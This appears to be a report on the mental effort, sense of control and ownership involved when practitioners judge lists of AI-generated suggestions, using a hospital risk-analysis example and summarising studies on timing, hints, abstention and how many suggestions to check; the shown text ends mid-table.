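# Working with AI-generated suggestions: mental effort, control and ownership

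## The task, and what load, agency and ownership mean

When professionals work with AI-generated suggestions, they ask an AI model for a list of possible items, decide whether to accept, change or reject each one, and take responsibility for the result. A doctor might ask for diagnoses that fit a set of symptoms, or an engineer for possible fixes to a fault. Each suggested item is a *candidate*, and the professional who judges it is a *practitioner*. Researchers study how much mental effort this work takes, whether people feel in control while they do it, and whether they regard the outcome as their own.

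### Five steps

The practitioner first asks, which means deciding that a list would help and wording the request. Next comes receiving: reading the candidates and working out what each one means. Checking is the search for evidence that a candidate is true and relevant, and for anything important that the whole list lacks. Selecting settles which candidates go into the result, and in what form. Last, the practitioner answers for the result, by signing it, defending it to colleagues and living with the consequences if it turns out wrong. (The order is looser in practice. A check often exposes a gap that sends the practitioner back to ask again.)

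In an invented example, a hospital is about to replace the software that doctors use to send drug orders to the pharmacy. A hospital analyst has to give the patient-safety committee a list of what could go wrong. The analyst describes the system to an AI model, asks for possible failures and gets twelve. One is that a doctor could pick the wrong drug because two similar names sit next to each other in a menu. Another is that the software might file an order twice when a ward loses its network connection. A third is a failure in the link to the billing software, but the new system has no such link. The analyst keeps seven of the suggestions unchanged, rewords two and rejects three, including the one about billing. The analyst then adds a failure the model did not propose, which is that nobody reviews night-time orders before a nurse acts on them, because no pharmacist works between midnight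 and six. The analyst sends the ten items to the committee under their own name.

Real teams do very similar work. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed the possible benefits and harms of an AI application, some with AI suggestions and some without. One application was a tool for allocating donor kidneys. The teams produced ideas, grouped them and then decided what to do about the risks, and the five steps above fit fairly well into those three stages.

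Asking AI for a list of candidates differs from having it do the whole job, where the analyst would ask for a finished risk assessment and read it through, and the model would already have done the selecting. It also differs from asking for a single recommendation. If the model proposes one failure as the most serious, the analyst has one thing to judge and can compare it with their own view. With a list, the analyst has to judge every candidate, choose among them and consider what is missing. A list therefore saves some of the work of coming up with items but adds work elsewhere. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, describe this as a shift of work from producing an answer to wording a request, evaluating the reply and fitting it into the larger task. Whether the job has been delegated depends on what the practitioner does, so an analyst who asks for twelve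 candidates and forwards them all unread has delegated it even though the output was a list.

Forwarding the list unread would also be a clear case of *overreliance*, which means giving AI output more weight than it deserves. Accepting a lot of AI output is not in itself overreliance. If all twelve candidates were sound and the analyst had good evidence of that, keeping them all would be right.

### Cognitive load

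*Cognitive load* is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory, which holds whatever they are thinking about at the moment. The concept comes from educational psychology, and *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) gives the standard account of it. Working memory can handle only a few new pieces of information at a time, but this limit practically vanishes for material already organised in long-term memory. The paper distinguishes three kinds of load.

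*Intrinsic load* comes from the complexity of the task itself. Sweller and colleagues gauge it by how many interacting elements a person has to hold in mind at once. To judge whether a lost connection could duplicate an order, the analyst has to consider together what the ward's computer does, what the server does when the connection returns and what the pharmacist then sees. Knowledge reduces the load by letting a person treat several elements as one. A fluent reader of English takes in the word "characteristics" as one element, while someone just learning the alphabet has to work through a row of separate squiggles. An analyst who spent ten years in a hospital pharmacy therefore faces a lower intrinsic load from the same twelve candidates than a newcomer does. On this account, intrinsic load changes only if the task changes or the person becomes more expert.

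*Extraneous load* comes from how the material is presented and what the reader has to do with it. If the twelve candidates arrive as a page of dense prose with no indication of which screen or module is at issue, the analyst has to keep flipping between the list and the system's manual, which takes a lot of effort and adds nothing to the assessment.

*Germane load* is the productive effort that goes into understanding. In 1998 Sweller and colleagues treated it as a third kind of load, which added to the total and took up the room that extraneous load left free. If germane load filled that room, better presentation should leave total load unchanged, but numerous experiments found that total load fell. Sweller and colleagues now use the term for the share of working memory that a person spends on the intrinsic difficulty of the task, and no longer count it as a separate load. *Cognitive Load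 Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues, 2026), a review that Sweller co-wrote, lists only intrinsic and extraneous load. Germane load is still a useful name for effort that nobody should try to design away, such as the analyst's effort to understand how a duplicate order could reach a patient.

Load is different from time spent and reported effort, though it is easy to confuse with them. Waiting ten minutes for the pharmacy to return a call takes time but uses almost no working memory. Darejeh and colleagues treat completion time as an indirect sign, an effect from which researchers infer load. Effort is what a person puts in, and reported effort is what they later believe they put in. An analyst who accepts everything on a difficult list late on a Friday spends little time and effort, though the list is as demanding as it would have been on Monday morning.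 Reported effort can also differ between people given the same amount of time. Ma and colleagues gave people 15 minutes to prepare for a fictional negotiation. On a seven-point scale, those who received a finished AI analysis rated the mental effort of preparing at 6.55 on average, and those who built up the same kind of analysis in conversation with the AI rated it at 6.17.

### Agency, and four things it is not

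The *sense of agency* is the feeling of causing and controlling one's actions and their results. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, describes two levels of it. The *feeling of agency* is an immediate, wordless background sense of control that accompanies voluntary movement. The *judgement of agency* comes when a person asks "did I do that?" and uses beliefs and circumstances to answer. The two levels can conflict. Suppose the analyst clicks to delete a candidate, nothing happens for three seconds, and then two candidates disappear. The deletion does not feel like the analyst's doing, but nobody else is at the keyboard, so the analyst concludes that the click must have caused it.

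Most laboratory work on agency concerns small movements like that click. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, separates agency over decisions, bodily movements and outcomes, and argues that researchers have largely neglected decisions. This neglect matters for AI suggestions because a list of candidates influences what a person decides before it influences how they move the mouse.

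*Decision agency*, in the sense Ma and colleagues give it, is the feeling of controlling how the work proceeds, including what to accept, revise or ignore. A person can have the basic sense of agency without it. Imagine that the analyst's software shows one candidate at a time, in a fixed order, with a button to accept and a button to reject. Every click feels like the analyst's own act. The analyst may still feel like a passenger, with no say over what comes up next or whether to go back. (Neither feeling is the same as self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability. The analyst may be quite sure of being able to assess medication software and still feel that the tool is running the session.)

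*Psychological ownership* is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. Ma and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, list three routes to it: controlling the thing, knowing it intimately and investing oneself in it. Because control is only one route, someone can direct a process freely and still not feel that the product is theirs. The analyst might choose every item without any pressure, then reread the finished list a week later and find ten sentences that sound like somebody else. In their experiment, Ma and colleagues assigned 800 people, recruited online without regard to negotiating experience, to prepare either without AI or with one of three AI tools. Average decision agency was between 5.04 and 5.12 out of 7 in all four groups, but ownership was about 0.4 standard deviations lower among people with AI than among people without it. This is decent evidence that agency and ownership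 are distinct, although a single study of a 15-minute exercise with nothing at stake cannot establish how large the gap is for professionals.

*Formal responsibility* is the duty to answer for a result because of a role, a contract or the law. It does not depend on what the person feels. If the head of the analyst's department signs the list without opening the file, the head is formally responsible for ten items that they neither chose nor read, and may have no sense of agency over any of them.

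*Actual control* is how far a person's own judgement determines the result, whether or not they feel in control. People are quite bad at noticing when they lack it. Moore describes St. Louis cab drivers, observed by the sociologist Henslin in the 1960s, who threw dice hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one. Moore also notes that people keep pressing the buttons at pedestrian crossings, though in many places a timer runs the lights and the button does nothing. An analyst's lack of control can be less obvious. Suppose the request to the model was for "software failures", and all twelve candidates concern software. The analyst weighs them carefully, rejects three and feels thoroughly in control. But the wording of the request and the model's reply have together excluded staffing, training and paper backups, and choosing carefully among the twelve cannot bring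 them back. Conversely, an analyst who has rewritten nearly everything may feel they had little control.

In this report, "ownership" always means ownership of work. Psychologists also use "sense of ownership" for the feeling that a body part, a sensation or a thought is one's own. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* (Braun, Debener and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known demonstration of this feeling, the rubber hand illusion. The experimenter hides a participant's real hand, puts a rubber one in view and strokes both hands in time with each other, and most participants come to feel that the rubber hand is their own.

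### How researchers measure these things

Researchers mostly measure load, agency and ownership with questionnaires. For decision agency, Ma and colleagues asked people to rate whether they controlled the preparation, whether they could choose which suggestions to use, revise or ignore, and whether the system constrained them (reverse-scored). For ownership, people rated whether the preparation felt like their own work, whether they felt responsible for its content and whether it reflected their own reasoning. The responsibility item measures a feeling, which is separate from formal responsibility. *Punchline with(out) purpose*, a study of humour in teaching, measured the kinds of load with a seven-item scale by Klepsch and colleagues. It used statements such as "This task was very complex" for intrinsic load and "The design of this task was unfavourable for learning" for extraneous load.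 For germane load, people rated how much they had tried to understand everything correctly.

The *NASA Task Load Index*, or NASA-TLX, is a standard questionnaire for perceived workload, which NASA traces to Sandra Hart's work at its Ames Research Center in the 1980s. It has two parts. After a task, people rate six scales, each a line with 20 equal intervals that convert to a score from 0 to 100. They also go through all 15 possible pairs of the six scales and pick, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times a person picks a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. With invented ratings for the analyst, the arithmetic looks like this:

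| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and searching the task required | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to reach their level of performance | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Performance | How successful they think they were (good is low, poor is high) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
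| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity the task required | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Overall** | | | **15** | **980 / 15 ≈ 65** |

An unweighted average of the six ratings would be about 51, so the weights affect the score considerably here. Mental demand and effort have separate scales, which fits the distinction between what a task requires and what a person puts in. However, the index measures overall workload and doesn't separate intrinsic from extraneous load.

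People can hardly put the immediate feeling of agency into words, so researchers measure it indirectly through *intentional binding*, the shortening of the perceived time between a voluntary act and its effect. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras introduced the usual test in 2002, and *Examining the effect of Libet clock stimulus parameters on temporal binding* (Ivanof, Terhune and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure in detail. A participant watches a clock whose hand goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds, presses a key whenever they like, and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later. The hand runs on for a random interval and stops, and the participant reports where it was pointing at the moment of the key press or, in a separate block of trials, the tone. Two more blocks supply baselines, one with key presses and no tone, the other with tones that the computer plays at random times.

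The error in each report is the perceived time minus the actual time. Binding is the average error when press and tone go together minus the average error in the matching baseline. In the first experiment by Ivanof and colleagues, at the usual clock speed, people judged a lone key press to be about 8 milliseconds too early and a press that caused a tone about 19 milliseconds too late, a shift of 27 milliseconds towards the tone. The perceived time of the tone moved about 60 milliseconds towards the press. Together, the shifts made the 250-millisecond gap seem about 87 milliseconds shorter. *Methodological Factors Involved in the Study of Temporal Binding* recounts that the effect did not appear in the original research when magnetic stimulation of the brain triggered the movement. This is the main reason for treating binding as a sign of agency, though some researchers now think it reflects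 perceived causation rather than intention.

None of these instruments measures actual control. Measuring it requires changing the suggestions and checking whether the conclusion changes. For example, researchers could give one group of analysts a list with a false candidate in it and another group a list without one, then count how many false items reach the committee. Formal responsibility can be established without an experiment because the hospital's rules specify who signs.

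## When to ask for suggestions, and who should start

In the invented hospital example, the analyst opened the AI model first and noticed only afterwards that nobody reviews night-time orders. The analyst could instead have written down every failure they could think of and then asked the model for more. The software could wait for a request or show suggestions unasked. It could give a short hint, such as "staffing at night", or a complete item ready to paste. It could always answer, or return nothing when it has no good answer.

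### Fifteen workshops on AI impact assessment

Govers and colleagues looked at most of these choices. Before the ten workshops mentioned earlier, which evaluated an AI tool, they held five with 28 other people to design it. The teams' last task was to propose mitigations (ways to reduce a risk).

In two of the design workshops, teams worked without AI and then described the help they would have liked, including an extra team member who contributed ideas. To fill that role, the researchers built a program that posted a new idea on the team's shared online board every five to seven minutes. The sixteen people in the other three design workshops tried it, and many disliked it. One reported that the group found the pop-ups "intrusive", partly because discussion stopped while everyone read them. Another called the tool "patronising". Participants asked instead for a tool that responded only when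 invited and gave hints in the early stages.

The final version worked that way. One button gave a hint of three to five words about an area the board did not yet cover. Other buttons wrote a complete risk or benefit, sorted the notes into groups, or looked up real incidents involving similar systems. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that is much weaker than current ones.

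In the evaluation, three teams used the tool to assess a companion chatbot and three assessed it without AI. Two more teams used it on the kidney-allocation system, and two assessed that system without AI. The teams with AI listed more of everything:

| Items listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, no AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
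| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

For the chatbot, that is 48% more items. Raters with legal or AI engineering backgrounds also scored the items from AI-assisted teams higher on six of eight quality measures, including plausibility and probability. The exceptions were the two creativity measures, novelty and uniqueness, although the AI-assisted teams' benefits scored slightly higher on novelty. For the kidney system, the ratings barely differed. With AI assistance, the risks were rated more specific to the application and the mitigations slightly more effective (3.85 against 3.68 out of 5), but the benefits were rated less specific.

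The paper's text reports a 22% increase for the kidney system, but the totals in its table, 138 and 98, give an increase of about 41%. The 22% is the increase in benefits alone. Either figure probably overstates the tool's effect, because the two kidney teams with AI had 14 members in total and the two without had 11. With so few teams, one unusually productive group could also change the totals a lot.

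After the chatbot workshops, people who had used AI rated their control at 2.89 out of 5 on average, against 2.04 for people who had not. For the kidney system there was no reliable difference (1.99 against 2.36). These ratings don't measure decision agency, because people were rating how much control they would feel they had if they were responsible for assessing, designing or developing the AI system under discussion, not their control over the team's list. Someone could think they would be able to manage a companion chatbot and still feel that the brainstorming tool controlled the session.

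The tool could have written the entire list, but fewer than 25% of the teams' ideas came directly from it. Teams mostly used it when they ran out of ideas or time, and one participant said nobody in the group had wanted to use it before they had ideas of their own. Teams were happy to give it tedious jobs such as grouping notes. When time was short, though, one team became "less critical of what the tool said".

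Govers and colleagues' evaluation did not test their conclusion that AI which responds to requests outperforms AI which offers ideas unprompted. All five AI-assisted teams had the on-request version, and the comparison teams had no AI. The case against unrequested ideas rests on comments from sixteen people about an early prototype. That prototype also wrote longer notes than the final tool, so some of their annoyance may have been about the amount of reading.

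### Thinking first, and asking before the choice

The wish to have one's own ideas first has some experimental support. In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 people wrote a short essay on the four-day working week. One group had no AI, and another could ask a chatbot to write text from the start. For a third group, the chatbot acted only as a tutor until the essay contained a position and at least one supporting claim, after which it would also write text. A fourth group got the same writing help after a similar delay, whatever they had written by then. Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages for errors without using AI.

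People who had to take a position first spent longer on the essay and reported more effort than people with the unrestricted chatbot, but they finished checking faster, and total time did not differ significantly. They also checked faster than people who had only waited, and spotted errors about as accurately. This suggests that thinking mattered more than delay, although the researchers recruited the waiting group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Su and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Qin and colleagues, in which writers who developed ideas before consulting a language model produced more original ideas than writers who had the model from the start.

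AI suggestions can come too late to help. In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 148 three-person teams worked on a product-design task, with 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best ones, and 10 to review. Some teams had an AI model during the search, and others had the same model for the same length of time during selection. Expert raters scored the early group's proposals 0.62 standard deviations higher for creativity. Teams with late access did no better than teams with no AI, and teams with access throughout did no better than teams with early access alone.

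How the teams generated and selected ideas explains this result. Teams with early access reached the selection stage with about 20 distinct ideas and cut them to fewer than three proposals. Teams with late access reached it with about four ideas. They then used the AI to search again, spending 29% of their requests on new options, compared with 11% for teams that had the AI from the start. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI. The late ideas were more likely to be submitted almost word for word, sometimes without ever appearing in the team's chat.

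For example, if the quality of ideas is spread evenly between 0 and 10 and a team can tell good ideas from bad, the best two of four ideas score 7 on average, and the best two of twenty score about 9.3. If the team picks the best two of four and then adds a late idea without comparing it with anything, the average falls to about 6.3, because an unexamined idea scores 5 on average. The team must also divide among three proposals the time it would have spent on two.

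However, breadth matters more in a hazard list than in a product pitch, because the patient-safety committee would rather read one weak item than miss a serious one. In Huang and colleagues' data, a bonus of only 0.1 points per proposal was enough to put late access ahead of no AI. Their teams also knew that scoring would take quantity into account, which gave them a reason to keep late ideas. In the analyst's work too, late items tend to arrive when nobody has time to examine them.

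Together, these experiments suggest that the best time to ask for suggestions is after the practitioner has some ideas of their own but before they start choosing among them. Huang and colleagues argue that this resolves the apparent conflict with Qin's result, because both groups of writers in that experiment consulted the model before any selection took place. It also narrows the advice from Govers and colleagues to use less AI early and more later, since late help with grouping and refining looks safe enough but late requests for new items do not. No experiment has yet compared asking at this point with asking at the very start and then choosing carefully. A tight deadline may also change the best time to ask. Su and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhi and colleagues, in which early access to a language model helped people's critical thinking when time was short but could harm it when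 they had plenty.

### Suggestions that appear on their own

Whether unrequested suggestions are a nuisance depends heavily on what they interrupt. The writers in *Reactive Writers* (2026) used a tool that proposed a sentence whenever they paused typing for a second or two. They described losing their half-formed thoughts and judging the AI's sentence instead, and one typed fast to keep the suggestions away. In *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), one writer called the unrequested help "meddlesome", but neither workload on the NASA-TLX nor perceived ownership changed significantly. Programmers in a five-day field study, *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), took less time to interpret unrequested suggestions than replies they had asked for. However, they mostly asked when they wanted information, and the unrequested suggestions were more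 often code they could use at once, so the comparison is not quite fair.

Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, compared the two arrangements more directly, using sliding-block puzzles. One group of 22 people pressed a button when they wanted the AI to make some moves. Another 22 set a timer beforehand, and the AI stepped in whenever they had been idle for that long. Both groups solved the puzzles about equally well and reported similar workload. The timer group rated the AI as more helpful, but the difference was reliable only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people used or how far they got. The timer group did not report a loss of agency, but they had chosen the conditions for the help, which makes it very different from an uninvited pop-up. The AI also moved the pieces itself, so people had no suggested moves to judge.

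For professional work, it is still unclear whether the user or the AI should start. *Agency Over Time* (Sarraf and Iden, 2026) describes a four-week experiment on a business consulting task that varies who starts and how far the user can steer the AI. Sarraf and Iden expect user-initiated help to strengthen users' sense of agency, but have published only the design and hypotheses so far.

Unrequested suggestions can add mental effort even when they arrive while the user is waiting for the AI, when there is less to interrupt. AI agents now often work for several minutes on a single request, and Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, built a side panel for those minutes. It listed decisions the agent had made without instructions and directions the user might explore next. Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried it while making videos or small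 web applications. With the panel, they spent 13% of the waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it, and their attention felt less scattered. But their median rating of mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5 out of 7.

Part of that demand came from thinking about the task, which people welcomed and which corresponds to germane load. The rest came from working out what a suggestion meant and how it related to their current work, which is closer to extraneous load. This was harder when suggestions were further from the current work. One participant found "thinking one step ahead" comfortable, but described a loop in which a new suggestion arrived before they had finished with the last one. Suggestions could also address the wrong level of the problem. A designer who wanted advice on spacing and fonts got questions about an algorithm, which she had deliberately left to the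 agent.

For the hospital analyst, a suggestion about staff training would come too early if they were still working out whether a lost connection could duplicate an order. The interviews Pu and colleagues held before building the panel had similar findings to the workshops. People wanted help they could start themselves and easily ignore.

### Hints or complete items

A hint leaves the analyst to develop the item. Given the hint "staffing at night", the analyst knows where to look but still has to discover that no pharmacist is on duty and work out the consequences. A complete item saves that work, but the analyst has to read, understand and judge it, and it is in somebody else's words.

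People tend to prefer hints when they are still working on the problem. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, 15 of the 22 people who had no AI said they would have wanted small nudges or clues, often no more than a single move. People who got whole moves sometimes could not see the reason for them, and a few suspected the moves were random. There is less evidence on performance. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* compared several designs of AI assistant, and the version with guided hints led to the best results, with a large effect on a problem-solving task. Because the study concerned learning, it is stronger evidence that hints build understanding than that they produce a better list.

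Practitioners can use both hints and complete items, as the final tool in the workshops allowed. Hints seem most useful at the start, when they can still lead someone in a new direction. Once the practitioner has followed up the hints, complete items are a good way to find out what is still missing.

### When the AI gives no answer

A system that abstains gives no advice in some cases, typically because its confidence is low. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to this. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered, saw any advice from the AI and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time. The other group read beforehand that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and on two of the decisions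 the AI displayed "No advice available".

The effect depended on how expert people thought they were, and their actual accuracy did not predict how they reacted. Among the most confident 30%, abstention cut the reported mental burden from 2.64 to 2.14 on a five-point scale. On the last two decisions, where everyone got advice, confident people who had experienced abstention accepted it 53% of the time, compared with 38% for equally confident people who had received advice throughout. For everyone else, the burden stayed at 2.81 and acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, a drop too small to be reliable.

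Abstention seems to have kept confident people from starting to ignore the advice. On questions they had initially got wrong, both confident groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first silence (61% and 57%). Afterwards the rate held up at 67% in the group with silences but fell to 41% in the group with constant advice. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement. That is plausible, but they estimate that the lower burden accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of acceptance, so most of the 15-point gap needs another explanation.

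The researchers chose at random which decisions came without advice, and all the advice they gave was sound. The results therefore show the effect of fewer interruptions, but not of real abstention, where a system holds back its doubtful answers. Higher acceptance is also not a good goal in itself, because some advice outside the laboratory will be wrong.

A model that abstains when asked for a list would return fewer candidates, or none for some part of the system. If the analyst asks about the link to the allergy records and gets no candidates, there may be no plausible failure, or the model may have had too little information to propose one. The analyst should ask the model which is the case, and should never treat an empty reply as a sign that the link is safe.

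### An order of work for the analyst

For the medication-ordering software, the evidence supports roughly this order:

1. Before opening the model, the analyst writes down the failures they can already see, each with a cause and a way it could harm a patient. They stop when new ones dry up. No experiment has established how long this should take. Any automatic suggestions stay switched off.
2. The analyst shows the model this list and asks it to name, in a few words each, areas that the list does not cover. If one reply is "staffing at night", the analyst works out the failures there.
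3. The analyst asks for complete candidates while there is still time to examine them. The request tells the model to leave out anything it has no basis for and to point out where it lacks information.
4. The analyst closes the list and chooses, judging their own items and the model's on the same terms. From then on, the model helps only with grouping and wording.
5. A candidate that turns up later goes through the same comparison, and a colleague sees it before it goes in. If it could kill a patient, the analyst reopens the list, even if the committee has to wait a day.

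If the committee meets in an hour, it is reasonable to start at the third step. In that case, the analyst should set aside time for checking before asking for suggestions, because teams are uncritical when rushed.

The clearest sign that an analyst asked too early is that they cannot name a failure they thought of without the model. Another is that their additions are all variations on the model's suggestions, e.g. three more pairs of similar drug names. They may also struggle to say what would have made them reject an item, because they had no view of the system to compare it with. The remedy is to put the list away, walk through one order from the ward to the pharmacy, and write down what could go wrong at each point.

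The document often shows when an analyst has asked for suggestions too late. The list gets longer after the analyst has supposedly finished choosing, the newest items still have the model's wording, and nobody else on the team has seen them. If the analyst cannot remember rejecting any late suggestions, they probably did not compare them with anything, and the items should come out until someone does.

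## How many suggestions to ask for

After making their own list, the analyst can ask the model for complete candidates. A model can write thirty possible failures almost as easily as five, so the limit is the time and attention of the person who has to check whether each one is real.

### What one more candidate brings, and what it costs

Later suggestions usually add less than earlier ones, because a model tends to list the likeliest items first and each useful item the analyst accepts leaves fewer to find. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for classifiers, which are models that pick a label from a fixed list. When the task was to name the object in a photograph, the classifier's top label was right 83% of the time, and the right label was among its top three 95% of the time. On the harder task of naming the emotion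 in a Reddit comment, the same figures were 67% and 94%. Extra suggestions are therefore more useful on hard questions.

A hazard list has many right answers, so the value of additional suggestions probably falls more slowly than when only one answer is right. Even so, the twentieth way for a drug order to go wrong is likely to be far-fetched or a variation on an earlier one.

The effort of checking a suggestion doesn't fall in the same way. To find out whether the software could file an order twice, the analyst has to learn how the server handles a lost connection, and this takes as long for the twelfth candidate on the list as for the second. Late candidates may even take longer, because obscure failures are harder to look up and the analyst has to compare each new item with everything they have already accepted. In *VidTune*, Huh, Fraser and colleagues (2026) watched eight video creators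 use an AI music generator. The creators described reviewing the tracks as the bottleneck. They forgot how earlier tracks sounded and replayed them. A written list probably causes less of this trouble, because text is much easier to skim than music.

### A stopping rule

If candidates get less useful and no cheaper to check, a simple rule follows. Go on to the next candidate as long as

(chance that it is useful) × (value of a useful candidate) > (cost of checking it).

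A candidate is useful if it is true, relevant and not already on the analyst's list. Value and effort need the same unit, and minutes are convenient. A value of 20 minutes means the analyst would work for up to 20 minutes to get one more useful candidate.

The rule works because each candidate changes the total time saved by the time it is expected to save minus the time it takes to consider. If each new candidate is less likely to help than the last and takes at least as long to consider, then every candidate after the first one that loses time will lose time too. Stopping just before that first one saves the most time overall.

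The following figures for the analyst are invented to illustrate the rule. The first candidate has an 80% chance of being useful, and each later one is 85% as likely to be useful as the one before it, so the chance for the k-th candidate is 0.8 × 0.85^(k−1). A useful candidate is worth 20 minutes, and checking each one takes 4 minutes.

| Candidate | Chance it is useful | Expected value (minutes) | Useful items so far | Net gain so far (minutes) |
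|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 80% | 16.0 | 0.8 | 12.0 |
| 3rd | 58% | 11.6 | 2.1 | 29.2 |
| 5th | 42% | 8.4 | 3.0 | 39.3 |
| 9th | 22% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 46.0 |
| 10th | 19% | 3.7 | 4.3 | 45.7 |
| 15th | 8% | 1.6 | 4.9 | 37.3 |
| 20th | 4% | 0.7 | 5.1 | 22.5 |

The ninth candidate is worth 4.4 minutes and takes 4 to check, so the analyst should check it. The tenth is worth only 3.7, so they should stop after nine, with about 4.1 useful items and a net gain of 46 minutes. Continuing to twenty would take another 44 minutes and produce about one more useful item, halving the net gain.

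The analyst in the original example kept nine of twelve candidates, far more than these figures allow, but had not written a list first. Many of the nine would have been on that list, and candidates already on the list don't count as useful here.

The best number of suggestions depends heavily on how long each one takes to check. If each check takes 8 minutes, the analyst should stop after five candidates. If the model names the screen and the section of the manual for each candidate and a check takes only 2 minutes, the analyst should go on to thirteen. If the first check takes 4 minutes and each later one takes half a minute longer than the one before, because there is more to compare it with, the analyst should stop after six. Reducing extraneous load therefore makes a longer list worth having, as well as making the work more pleasant.

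But small errors in the number hardly matter. With 4-minute checks, any list of seven to eleven candidates comes within a minute and a half of the best result. The arithmetic also assumes that the analyst judges every candidate correctly. Mistakenly accepted candidates, covered in the section on checking, make long lists even less attractive.

The analyst can't know in advance how likely the next candidate is to be useful, but can work out a break-even rate by dividing the minutes a check takes by the minutes a useful candidate is worth. That rate is one useful candidate in five if a check takes 4 minutes, and two in five if it takes 8. The analyst can then keep a tally and stop when the recent rate falls below break-even. A very short run of useless candidates is weak evidence that it has. If half of the candidates are still useful, two useless ones in a row will occur a quarter of the time,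 but five in a row only about 3% of the time. If just one in five is useful, five useless ones in a row will occur about a third of the time, so it is reasonable to stop after five.

### Where the rule fails

The rule adds up the value of every useful item, which is wrong when the practitioner needs only one. An engineer repairing a fault gains nothing from a second fix once one has worked, so the engineer should try the fixes one at a time and stop at the first success. With the chances above, and assuming the fixes succeed or fail independently, this takes about 1.3 checks on average.

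If the candidates are ideas that vary in quality, another idea helps only if it beats the best so far. Suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The best of n ideas then scores 10n/(n+1) on average, which is 8 for four ideas, 9 for nine and about 9.5 for twenty. Going from nine ideas to twenty therefore adds about half a point. Whether that justifies judging eleven more ideas depends on the project, but it might well for a company choosing its only product for the year.

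Overlap between items is a more common problem. If the third, sixth and eighth candidates all concern drugs with similar names, one change to the menu would deal with all of them, and the committee would learn almost nothing from the sixth and eighth. The analyst should therefore estimate the chance that a candidate adds something to the items already accepted, because this chance falls faster down the list than the chance that the candidate is true.

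Overlap can also make the analyst stop too soon. Models often write several items on one theme before moving to another. The chance of a useful item may fall during a run of menu problems and rise sharply when the list reaches staffing, so an analyst who stops during the menu items never sees the staffing ones. Asking separately about each part of the system mostly solves this.

The rule is least trustworthy when missing one item could be catastrophic. The formula is still correct, but its answer then depends on a probability that nobody can estimate. Suppose the analyst would spend 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, to find a failure that could kill a patient. If the twentieth candidate has a 1 in 200 chance of being such a failure, it is worth 12 minutes, three times as long as it takes to check. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, it is worth 1.2 minutes and the analyst should stop.

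In that situation the analyst should judge the search by its coverage, not by the number of suggestions. They can follow a drug order from the ward to the patient, look for ways each stage could cause serious harm, and stop only when they have examined every stage, even if they find few problems. Asking for a longer list gives much less protection. If the request was for "software failures", suggestions 21 to 40 will be software failures too, and asking a night nurse or reading old incident reports would probably reveal more.

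### One analysis, three or nine

An AI agent that analyses data makes many choices, such as which statistical model to use, and different defensible choices can lead to different results. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people judge better when they also see the results of choices the agent did not make, and how seeing these alternatives affects their cognitive load.

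The researchers recruited 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. Participants considered two questions, whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and how size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses of the same data, with results that ranged from negative to positive. Each participant saw one analysis for one question. For the other question, half of the participants saw three analyses and half saw nine. Everyone stated what they believed before and after seeing the analyses.

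The main measure was the weight people gave to an extreme result, calculated as the change in their belief divided by the distance between their first belief and that result. Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 gives it a weight of 0.6. People who saw several analyses gave the extreme result 0.28 less weight than people who saw one, and their final beliefs were closer to the median of the nine. They also spent 138 seconds longer on the results. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated intrinsic load 0.67 points higher and extraneous load 0.41 points higher. They rated germane load 0.18 points higher, but the uncertainty interval included zero.

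Alternatives probably help less on average than they did in this experiment, where the single analysis was always the lowest or the highest of the nine. The researchers chose these extremes deliberately, to find out whether people anchor on one defensible result. In real use a single analysis will often be close to the middle, and someone who relies on it will make only a small error.

There is still a good case for seeing more than one suggestion, because most people did not come up with alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative model or variable.

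Going from three analyses to nine changed much less:

| Measure | Nine compared with three | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the extreme result | 0.08 lower | 0.25 lower to 0.10 higher |
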